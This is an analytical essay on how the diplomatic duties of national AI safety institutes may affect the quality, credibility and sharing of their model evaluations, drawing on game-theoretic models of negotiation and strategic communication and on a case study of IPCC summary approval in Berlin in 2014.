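# When national AI safety institutes serve diplomacy more than technical evaluation

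## What national AI safety institutes do, and for whom

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan set one up in February 2024, and Canada, Singapore and France soon had similar bodies. Britain's body (the UK institute) opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body (the US centre), part of the Commerce Department, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

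Besides testing AI systems, staff at these institutes attend summits, negotiate agreements with their counterparts abroad and speak for their governments in meetings about AI. An institute has a dual role if it both produces technical findings and serves its government's foreign policy. People disagree about whether the diplomatic work harms the technical work, helps it or has no effect on it, and the answer may well differ between institutes.

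### Testing without regulatory powers

Most of these institutes are not regulators. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasted the US center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. British ministers ruled out a regulatory role for their institute from the start, writing in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would neither label any system safe nor take responsibility for a decision to release one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory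 powers. The European Union's AI Office is an exception. It tests models and represents the EU at meetings of institutes, but according to the essay *AI Safety Institutes*, on the OECD's AI policy site, it can also request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

An institute without such powers must ask developers for pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release, and a developer can refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute cannot compel any company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. They still rate its record highly and credit its pre-release testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

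### From access to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. The UK government initially planned to evaluate four things: abilities that could help someone commit crimes or make weapons, effects on society, safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. It did not intend any of these evaluations to be pass/fail.

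Testers first need access to the model. They may be able only to send it questions and read the answers ("black-box" access), or they may be able to inspect its internal workings as well ("white-box" access). They may get the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour. Next they choose a risk and a set of tasks that stand in for it, run the model on those tasks, and compare its scores with a baseline, such as an older model or a human expert. A low score is ambiguous, since the model may be weak or the testers may have failed to bring out what it can do. The British founding paper calls the second possibility the "evaluation-capability gap". The institute then writes a report, which may go to the developer, ministers, other governments or the public.

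A 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates most of these steps. The institute wanted to know how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models in the skills needed for cyber attacks. It needed nobody's permission to test the open models. It tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, alongside leading closed models, and reported that the two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use a lag in months, but not a table of task scores. Someone had to choose to present the result that way, though, and it supports both a headline that open models are catching up and one that they are still behind.

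### Technical and diplomatic tasks

Besides testing, the institutes' technical work is to do research and help write standards. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, gives grants to outside researchers and releases many of its testing tools publicly. The standards describe how developers should test, secure and document their models. They are mostly voluntary, but can become binding if laws refer to them.

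The institutes had diplomatic tasks from the beginning. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, opens with both the institute's testing work and a plan to "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety". The institute also became the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI that the Bletchley countries had agreed to produce. In May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the US institute's strategy with the hope that the rules for AI would be, in the US Department of Commerce's words, "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". This is a foreign-policy aim, though it sounds benign. The Trump administration was blunter a year later, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the renamed centre the task of representing American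 interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Much of the diplomacy consists of agreements between institutes. Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff and information, and Britain and Canada agreed to share computing resources. In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). This led that November to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten institutes and offices. The leaders envisaged sharing information about models "as appropriate" and creating evaluations jointly "where appropriate", but did not specify who would judge what was appropriate.

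Diplomatic and technical work are hardest to tell apart in standards. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the practices that developers most urgently need. The subject is thoroughly technical, but the paper opens with a commitment that the Prime Minister had made at the United Nations three weeks earlier, and the institute's staff present their work as a way of delivering it.

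In 2023 British ministers promised to share the institute's results with other countries "where advanced AI models will be deployed", which includes nearly every country. In its current description of itself, the institute mentions policymakers in Britain and in "allied governments". The wording of a web page may not mean much, but this second audience is much smaller and excludes China.

### Who chooses, who publishes, who edits

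Since the same people often do both jobs, an institute's mandate rarely settles which job is leading in a given case. Three questions about who holds the decision are more useful:

1. Who chooses what the institute tests?
2. Who decides what it publishes?
3. Who may change the text?

An institute puts technical evaluation first if its technical staff choose which models to test based on how capable or widely used they are, and diplomacy first if a minister chooses them by the developer's nationality. The distinction is not always clear, because a government can have good technical reasons to examine foreign models that its citizens and companies use. In that case, it matters whether the testers would treat domestic models the same way.

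Withholding a report proves little by itself, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and developers have trade secrets. Selective publication, which means releasing some findings and withholding others according to whom they help, is suspicious. Outsiders can detect it only from a pattern across many reports, and only if they know the unpublished ones exist.

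Changes to the text are the hardest to see from outside, because readers normally get only the final version. A developer can correct a factual error, or a security official can remove a dangerous detail, without changing the finding, but an official who softens a conclusion after the results are in has changed it. The three questions can also have different answers within one institute. Scientists may choose the tests and write the whole report while a minister's office decides whether to release it.

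### What the dual role could change

The dual role could affect three parts of an institute's work. The first is evaluation quality, which depends on whether the tests measure the risk they are meant to measure, with enough access and effort, and whether the report states their limits. The second is credibility, or how far an audience believes that a finding reports what the tests showed. The third is information-sharing, which covers what institutes, including those in rival states, tell each other about methods, results and incidents. An institute can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. For example, audiences abroad may not believe the results of a careful test, and two friendly institutes may freely exchange unreliable results.

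Scholars of environmental policy have studied a similar problem for longer. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined how scientific information reaches decision makers in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that people act on information only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information is relevant to a decision its audience faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credible information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate, which is a slightly broader standard than belief in a single test report. Information is legitimate when its audience believes the process behind it was fair and took their interests into account. Cash and colleagues restated the finding in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*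 (2003), writing that science is more likely to influence action when institutions manage the boundary between science and action in a way that raises all three attributes at once.

Two parts of their account matter for AI safety institutes. First, the attributes are judgements that vary by audience, so a report can be credible to one audience and not to another. Second, a report that falls short on one attribute can fail even if it is strong on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions its experts had asked. AI standards may instead fall short on legitimacy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that could write them. It rates the Seoul signatories alone as high in expertise but low in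 legitimacy, and gives a group open to all countries the opposite ratings.

Strengthening one attribute can also weaken another. Cash and colleagues argue that involving decision makers in the work makes the experts more likely to answer the right questions, but can reduce credibility if politics appears to have biased the science. Separating the experts from decision makers has the opposite effect. The dual role puts decision makers very close to the experts' work.

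### The case for combining the roles

Access is probably the best argument for putting safety institutes in government. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, recall that before the Bletchley summit companies only briefed officials on the risks of their models, but at the summit they committed to independent testing. A laboratory without a prime minister's backing would have struggled to get that commitment. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, lists government status among the things that help institutes obtain models and bargain with reluctant companies. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons, which only a state can supply.

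The UK institute has £66 million a year, and the US centre has $10 million, about an eighth as much. This gap is weaker evidence for the effect of Britain's summit diplomacy than it seems, because the British government announced the first £100 million, for the taskforce that became the institute, in April 2023, half a year before the Bletchley summit. At the time of the summit, the government made a conditional promise to maintain the annual funding for the rest of the decade.

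Institutes also get a hearing from ministers. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published their letter the next day. De Zoete had himself been a prime minister's adviser on AI. Few technical bodies are so close to a head of government, and by Cash and colleagues' reasoning, that closeness should make the institute's work more salient. Taylor writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that the institute also benefits Britain abroad by keeping it in touch with both the United States and China.

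### The case against

Critics argue that few foreign officials can check an evaluation themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the process was run, and whether the organisation has been right before. People tend to discount a result if they think interests decided it. An institute whose mandate includes defending its country's companies abroad gives foreign officials a reason to suspect this, even if its testers are honest.

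Supporters of the dual role can point to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, which treats government association as a source of credibility in standard-setting. Both claims can be true, because a government's name on a report may reassure an ally or a domestic company but put off a rival state. The rival's reaction matters most if the aim is an agreement between rivals.

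Closeness to ministers may damage the tests as well as their reception. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, two former government officials say the US centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics of the arrangement worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, while others argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Even without an order, testers who know that their government is courting a company, or negotiating with its home state, may avoid questions whose answers would embarrass it.

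Institutes are less willing to share information if they suspect each other's motives. Results about unreleased models are often commercially sensitive and can touch on national security, so an institute that shares them must trust the recipient not to use them for its own side's advantage. Reports are also hard to verify. In 2023 the UK government complained that outsiders could not check the tests that AI companies ran on their own models. A foreign government has much the same problem when an institute reports on a closed model that only the institute has examined. It cannot tell whether the report is honest, and the institute's diplomatic duties give it a reason to doubt that it is.

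## Two-level games and why a test report is believed

A foreign government's doubts about a test report matter most when it is deciding whether to sign an agreement. Political scientists often analyse such decisions as a two-level game, in which each government bargains abroad and must also win approval at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, set out the idea using the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. The three governments kept almost all their promises. Putnam found that each contained a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it through alone. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant throughout.

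### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam splits a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification here means any decision at home that the agreement needs to take effect, with or without a vote. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Dictatorships and oligarchies also have a Level II. Japan's military, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) points out that formal ratification is rare, and treats voters as the ones who ratify, because leaders must satisfy them to stay in office. Agreements between AI safety institutes are mostly statements of intent, so their approval is also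 informal, and comes from ministries, developers and whoever controls the budget.

A government's win-set is all the Level I agreements that its constituents would approve in a yes-or-no vote. They cannot amend the text, because the other side would then have to agree to it again, so they compare the deal with having no deal, not with the deal they would have liked. The less they would lose by having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. Two governments can agree only on something that lies in both win-sets.

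Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government that could keep its word decides it would gain by cheating. In involuntary defection, the leader meant to keep the promise but could not get it ratified. This happened when American negotiators agreed to give up a customs rule, the American Selling Price, and Congress refused to abolish it. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of defection has occurred, and a government that cheated has an incentive to blame its legislature. AI testing is exposed to involuntary defection because a government may promise foreign testers access to its companies' unreleased models and then find that the companies refuse.

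A small win-set can help a negotiator. Thomas Schelling noticed in 1960 that someone who plainly cannot make concessions is in a strong position, and American diplomats used this in the 1970s when they warned Panama that the canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Putnam draws the two sides' win-sets as overlapping stretches of a line. If one side's stretch shrinks a little, the outcomes that side likes least drop out and the remaining ones favour it. If the stretch shrinks until the two no longer overlap, no deal is possible. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found in a formal model that a hawkish legislature helps its negotiator win concessions only under certain conditions.

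Negotiators have an incentive to understate their own win-sets, and they are poor judges of each other's. Putnam reports that most American officials at Bonn did not understand what Schmidt was doing at home.

### One report, two effects on a bargain

Suppose states A and B are negotiating how strictly governments must test advanced AI models, on a scale from 0 (no required tests) to 100 (every model must undergo demanding tests before release). A's government can ratify anything from 40 to 100 and B's anything from 0 to 60, so they can reach any agreement from 40 to 60.

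Now A's institute publishes an alarming report. If only people in A believe it, legislators there may decide that a weak agreement would give false comfort and refuse anything below 55. A's win-set becomes 55 to 100 and B's does not change, so only deals from 55 to 60 remain possible. A's negotiator has gained, because every possible deal is now stricter than most of the old ones, but a little more alarm at home would leave no possible deal. If people in B also believe the report and will now accept anything up to 85, the possible deals run from 55 to 85. That range is 30 points wide, compared with 20 before the report and 5 when only people in A believed it.

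| Who believes the report | A can ratify | B can ratify | Open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40–100 | 0–60 | 40–60 |
| Only A | 55–100 | 0–60 | 55–60 |
| Both | 55–100 | 0–85 | 55–85 |

The example depends on how alarm affects A, and the effect could be the opposite. Frightened constituents may also fear having no agreement at all, which by Putnam's reasoning enlarges a win-set. If A's minimum fell from 40 to 30 for this reason, the report would help the negotiations even if nobody in B believed it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people in A see a weak agreement as a first step or as a sham.

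B's officials can also see that A's negotiator gains from a report that frightens only A, unless it frightens A so much that talks collapse. They therefore have a reason to doubt the report before they read it.

### The institute as an informed endorser

Most legislators cannot judge a treaty's technical merits and rely on someone who can. Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, add such informants to the two-level game. In their model, a legislature has incomplete information about a trade agreement, and domestic lobbies tell it what they know. This makes cooperation between the two countries more likely, especially where it would otherwise have failed.

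Lobbies and experts have their own preferences, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), show that these can make an endorsement more believable. They model an American president who wants the Senate to approve an arms-control treaty. The president and one specialist legislator know whether the adversary will comply, while the legislator with the deciding vote knows only the probability that it will. A sufficiently dovish president would want to cut weapons even if the adversary were going to cheat, so the president's assurance that the treaty is safe does little to persuade that legislator. The specialist's endorsement is much more persuasive if the specialist is a hawk. It stays credible even when colleagues know that the president secured it with concessions on other military matters. These concessions may be large, as when Barack Obama agreed to a major modernisation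 of the nuclear arsenal to win approval of the New START treaty.

An AI safety institute plays the specialist's role in this model, except that it is unelected. It knows more about AI models than legislators do, and its verdict can persuade hesitant ones. The audience will interpret that verdict according to what it thinks the institute wants. If the institute belongs to a ministry that is keen on an agreement, a verdict that the agreement is safe to sign is weak evidence, while a verdict against signing is strong evidence.

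A published report can also reach the other side's constituents, which a hawkish senator's speech seldom does. Putnam calls it reverberation when pressure from abroad shifts opinion within a country. One German who was slow to support the 1978 stimulus plan explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had ended up supporting it. An institute's supporters hope for a similar effect, in which a technical body with a reputation for caution persuades people whom a foreign minister could not. But Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when people see its source as an adversary, and a government's rivals are likely to see an institute that represents it abroad that way.

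### How far a verdict should move belief

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough measure of how much political influence weakens a test report. Suppose that 30% of models are dangerous, and that an honest tester correctly flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tester flags 270 of the 300 dangerous ones and 70 of the 700 harmless ones. Since 270 of the 340 flagged models are dangerous, a reader who sees the verdict "dangerous" should raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 79%.

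Now suppose the tester's government wants that verdict, and in half of all cases dictates it whatever the tests found. The tester then flags 285 dangerous models and 385 harmless ones, and the same verdict should raise a reader's belief only to 43%. If the government always dictates the verdict, belief stays at 30% because the reader learns nothing from the report. Even a little interference weakens the report's effect. If the government dictates one verdict in ten, belief rises only to 67%.

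Better testing does not fix this. If the institute cut both its error rates from 10% to 1% while politics still dictated half its verdicts, belief that a model is dangerous after a "dangerous" verdict would rise only from 43% to 46%.

A verdict of "safe", by contrast, can only come from an actual test, because the government in this example never dictates it. It lowers the probability of danger to about 5% whether politics interferes in half the cases or in none. A finding that embarrasses the institute's own government is therefore as credible as it would be without political interference. The same logic applies to the hawkish senator.

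These calculations depend on what the reader thinks the tester does, which may be unfair to the tester. If foreign officials suspect a scrupulous institute of taking orders half the time, its report will move their estimate of the probability of danger to 43%. Its own legislators, who trust it, will move to 79%. If each group acts once it thinks danger is more likely than not, only the legislators will act. This is the same gap in belief that shrank the bargaining range between A and B.

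### What a biased institute can still convey

Even without dictating a report outright, a government may want its audience to react somewhat more strongly than the facts warrant, and the audience may know this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can get through under those conditions. In their model, a sender who knows something chooses a message, and a receiver reads it and acts. A false message is as easy to send as a true one, which is why economists call this "cheap talk".

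Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes. The true level of risk, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose a response, a, that matches the risk, and has a loss of (a − θ)². The sender wants the response to be higher by a fixed bias, b, and has a loss of (a − θ − b)². If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who found a risk of 0.40 would report 0.45. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would add more, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

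Broad grades can remain credible, because exaggerating then means jumping a whole grade, which overshoots what the sender wants. Each boundary has to fall where the sender is indifferent between the grades on either side. In this version of the model, each grade is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest grade has width w, then N grades have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

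With a bias of 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so the sender can convey at most three. These grades cover risks from 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. A sender who finds a risk exactly at the first boundary would like a response of about 0.18, which is equally far from the responses to the two neighbouring grades, 0.07 and 0.30. With a bias of 0.25, the expression is exactly 1 for two grades, but it must be less than 1, so the sender can use only a single grade that covers every risk and gives the receiver no information.

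Two features of this result are useful for thinking about institutes. The grades are widest at the end towards which the sender leans, so an institute whose government likes alarm can be precise about low risks but has to be vague about high ones. And a small bias costs less than one might expect. Three grades remove about four-fifths of the receiver's uncertainty, measured by the variance of θ. The sender shares in the loss, too. Wolitzky notes that with these preferences both sides do better when messages are more informative, so a government would often gain by making its institute visibly less biased. (The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected; the theorem itself stands.)

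When the sender's gain is exactly the receiver's loss, cheap talk achieves nothing. Rivals in a race are in roughly that position over who is ahead, but they share an interest in avoiding an accident that would hurt both. Wolitzky also presents a less pessimistic result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller with two goods wants the buyer to take either, so the buyer has no reason to believe that both are excellent, but can believe a statement about which is better. Similarly, an institute that wants to alarm everybody might be believable about which of two risks is worse.

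Institutes also have several audiences. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to two receivers and found that a sender can sometimes inform them with a public message when private messages to either would be useless. For example, an institute may be tempted to exaggerate its findings to an ally and play them down to a rival, but it cannot do both in a single public text. Confidential briefings can still be useful, because a mixture of public and private messages can convey more than either alone.

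### What readers can infer from silence

In cheap talk models, the sender can say anything. When readers can check test results, we can instead assume that the institute may withhold a result but may not falsify it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed this case in 1981 and reached a much more hopeful conclusion.

Suppose an institute wants readers to think well of its country's models. It has scored a model's safety between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and readers know that it has a score. If institutes never published, readers would assume 50, so any institute with a score over 50 would publish. Readers would then assume that an unpublished score was between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so institutes with scores over 25 would publish too. This repeats until readers treat silence as an admission of the worst possible score, which pushes institutes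 to publish even if nobody orders them to.

The argument fails if readers do not know whether a result exists. If they think the institute is as likely to have tested the model as not, silence may just mean there was no test, and the process stops early. The institute can hide any score below about 41, and readers who hear nothing will guess 41. A published list of the tests an institute has begun would prevent this without revealing dangerous details. The argument also fails if publishing is costly or hazardous, since institutes with good results then have a reason to keep quiet too.

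An institute also may not mind if readers think slightly worse of its results. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers senders whose message must include the truth but may also include other possibilities, as in "the score is at least 60". If a buyer's only choice is whether to buy, a high-quality seller may not mind being grouped with somewhat worse ones, as long as the sale goes through. A minister deciding whether to admit a foreign model to the market faces a similar yes-or-no choice.

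Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in earlier laboratory experiments, senders often withheld bad news and receivers remained too optimistic about what they had not been told. Intelligence analysts in a rival state are presumably more suspicious than the people in those experiments, but journalists and busy legislators may not be.

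An institute that publishes everything still chooses the test, and it can use that choice to influence policy heavily. Economists call the general problem Bayesian persuasion. Suppose again that 30% of models are dangerous, and that a foreign minister will restrict any model that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. An institute that wants restrictions can design a test that flags every dangerous model and three in seven of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 300 dangerous models and 300 harmless ones, so a flagged model is exactly 50% likely to be dangerous. The minister restricts all 600 flagged models despite knowing exactly how the test works, and the institute has not lied or withheld anything.

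In the standard version of that story, the sender must commit in advance to revealing the result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who is free to withhold results can sometimes do just as well, even when the receiver knows about the withholding. This requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment, and that the receiver can punish silence with a response the sender likes no better than any of the responses it hopes for. Readers' suspicion of silence therefore protects them from hidden results, but not from tests designed to persuade them.

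### Where the models fit badly

All these models treat the sender as one person with one aim. Putnam warned against this and suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun, because central decision-makers disagree about nearly everything important. An institute's scientists, its parent ministry and the foreign ministry may each want something different from a report. The direction of the bias may also depend on the subject, since a government may want to raise alarm about foreign models but reassure people about its own. A reader who does not know the direction of an institute's bias cannot tell which verdicts go against its interest.

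Putnam notes that a multinational company may sit at the domestic table in more than one country, as when both the home and host governments consult a mining firm. A large AI developer can likewise lobby in several capitals at once, and it can also decide whether an institute gets pre-deployment access. An institute may therefore need a developer's permission to learn the facts, whereas Putnam's negotiators and Crawford and Sobel's sender need no such permission.

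Professional norms discourage scientists from making false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives the problem its name, and Wolitzky's notes model it in the usual way, by subtracting from the sender's payoff an amount that grows as the message moves away from the truth. A scientist who would resign rather than sign a false result makes reports considerably more believable than cheap talk allows. But the same scientist may accept a delay, a narrower question or a decision not to publish. Such norms protect the wording of a report better than the choice of tests, so a government that wants to influence an institute will probably meet less resistance if it intervenes before testing starts or after the report is written than if it tries to change the findings.

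Some audiences can repeat the test if the model is open-weight, but not if it is closed. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) considers cases in between, where the receiver or a trusted third party can partly verify claims, and links greater verifiability to greater power for the sender to commit itself. It is therefore in an honest institute's own interest to make its work easy to check. But even if a second laboratory confirms a score, the test may not have measured the right thing.

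Several testers are in principle better than one. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which two senders report separately. The receiver believes them if they agree, and responds in a way that both dislike if they disagree. Each sender then tells the truth if it expects the other to. Wolitzky cautions that it may be unrealistic to assume such a response. Allied institutes that write a joint report also don't report separately, because they agree on the text before anyone else reads it. Agreement between institutes whose governments are rivals would be far better evidence.

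### Predictions

If these models describe technical bodies reasonably well, most of the following predictions should hold in the histories of climate assessment, test-ban seismology, weapons inspection in Iraq and AI safety institutes.

1. Findings that embarrass a body's own government persuade foreigners more than findings that suit it. It would count against this if rivals dismissed both kinds equally.
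2. An alarming finding that only one side believes makes agreement harder, while one that both sides believe makes it easier. The exception would be a case where fear of having no agreement made one side more flexible.
3. Where governments' interests diverge and officials can influence the text, the wording becomes broader and vaguer, particularly at the end of the scale their government favours.
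4. Political influence appears first in which tests a body runs and which results it publishes. Altered findings should be rarer, and staff should resist them more.
5. When others can repeat a test, even a partisan author's scores survive, and critics attack the choice of test or the interpretation. When nobody can, critics attack the author.
6. Withholding results damages a body's credibility only if its audience knows that the results exist.
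7. Institutes in rival states share methods and warnings of accidents before they share results about their own best models, because the results would also show who is ahead.
8. Closeness to government brings a technical body access, money and a hearing at home that it could not have got alone. Independent bodies that obtained the same access would weaken the case for the dual role considerably.

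## Climate science under government approval: the IPCC

Accredited observers can watch politics shape the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because government delegates edit each report's summary line by line in front of them. Outsiders usually have to guess how much politics has influenced a technical report. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its volunteer authors assess the published studies, and governments then decide what goes into the summary that ministers and journalists read. Many of the delegates also negotiate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), where governments use these findings to argue over who should cut emissions and who should pay. The IPCC is international, but its member governments have a dual role very similar to the one this report examines.

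### How a summary wins approval

Governments influence an IPCC report before drafting begins. Under the rules in force in 2014, which the IPCC (2013) had amended a few months earlier, they agree on the report's outline and nominate experts to write it. Observer organisations may also nominate experts. An elected bureau then selects authors for each of three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways of limiting it). The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and include authors from developing countries.

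Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. Meanwhile, the working group's co-chairs and some of its authors draft a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments comment on the summary in writing, then send delegates to a session of roughly five days to approve it. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the routine at these sessions. Each passage's authors sit on the podium, explain the evidence, and judge whether proposed wording still fits the chapters. If the argument drags on, interested delegates and authors form a "contact group" outside the hall to look for wording everybody can accept.

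Governments give the underlying chapters a weaker endorsement, which the IPCC calls acceptance. They agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, but do not go through them line by line because, according to the IPCC's rules, the chapters are too long and technical for a session to change much. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must describe the report as accepted by governments "but not approved in detail". Authors may still have to change a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they must list any such changes.

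Approval requires consensus, so one government can delay a sentence, but it can't always block it, because the session may record a dissent and move on. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi delegates objected to wording that a contact group had agreed without them. According to Hughes, they gave way when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a footnote.

Countries have equal formal standing in the IPCC but participate unequally. By Hughes's count, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the two most recent assessments, with the United States, Germany and Britain supplying over a third. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the final approval sessions Hughes studied, 104 had on average a single delegate, who can't be in two contact groups at once. Still, India and Saudi Arabia made about a quarter of the recorded interventions on the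 latest three working-group summaries. Approval is the main chance for developing countries that supply few authors to contest what scientists from rich countries have written, which matters for the legitimacy of the result.

### Berlin, April 2014: the income groups

Delegates met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary on mitigation for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The full report ran to more than 2,000 pages by 235 authors from 58 countries, and 900 experts had reviewed it (Knopf, 2014). Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and the hardest question in those talks was whether fast-growing economies such as China should take on duties like those of rich countries.

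Figures in the draft summary showed emissions from 1970 to 2010 for four groups of countries, which the World Bank classes as low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income. They showed that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing fast (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*). The UNFCCC negotiations used only two categories, developed and developing. Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation, said developing countries feared the four groups would help industrialised countries reframe the talks, according to Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate*.

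*Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* gives the fullest account of the dispute. Its author, Raman, works for an organisation sympathetic to developing countries. China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and many others opposed the income groups. They objected partly to the method, which put each country in one group for all forty years, so a country like South Korea, which was poor in 1970 and rich by 2010, would count as rich throughout. They also pointed out that the IPCC normally grouped countries by region, or as developed and developing. The European Union, the United States, Japan and several other rich countries defended the figures as sound science, although Raman reports that some of them also called the data a "weapon" for the negotiations.

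Several attempts at compromise failed. Sweden suggested an explanatory footnote, and the Netherlands suggested new wording that kept the groups. Once everyone had accepted that the figures would be deleted, the Netherlands and some of the authors tried to keep a reference in the summary to the chapters that contained them. The developing countries had that reference removed as well. After three days of work in a contact group, the session deleted four figures and all the paragraphs that went with them.

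The methodological complaint was fair, but it probably did not decide the matter. The IPCC (2014) lists thirteen delegations, including Saudi Arabia and the Maldives, that registered reservations about the income groups in the chapters, and prints most of their statements. The statements from the Bahamas and Jordan share whole paragraphs on why the grouping distorts the results. Bolivia was franker, conceding in the Spanish version of its statement that the classification is appropriate for scientific results and objecting only to its use in policy decisions.

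Eight years later the two sides had changed places. In 2022 the draft mitigation summary for the sixth assessment included a figure on investment that divided countries into developed and developing. The United States called this division outdated and pushed for income groups. The Third World Network reported that neither the United States nor China would give way, and the session dropped the figure. Rich and developing countries had each defended one classification as science when it suited them and opposed another when it didn't.

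### Berlin, April 2014: international cooperation

The second big cut was to a section on international agreements, which Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had drafted with Zou Ji. The authors in Berlin agreed on a text early on Monday, 7 April, but governments did not reach it until 10 p.m. on Friday. They would not discuss it in full session, so the co-chairs set up a contact group and gave the group two hours.

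The dispute had started over a sentence calling the UNFCCC "a primary international forum for climate negotiations". Raman describes a 45-minute argument in which developing countries wanted to call it the primary forum and the United States refused, saying the question was outside pure science. The final wording was "the main multilateral forum". Governments had also criticized the section in their written comments. One asked the authors to delete a statement that the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, does not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly.

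In the contact group, delegates removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reports that they deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly every explanation and example under the bold headings. More than once, they cut a sentence because one or two countries disliked it. Several delegates, perhaps most, introduced themselves as UNFCCC negotiators, and they were reviewing an assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had made. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" and blamed the procedure, not the delegates, who were doing their jobs.

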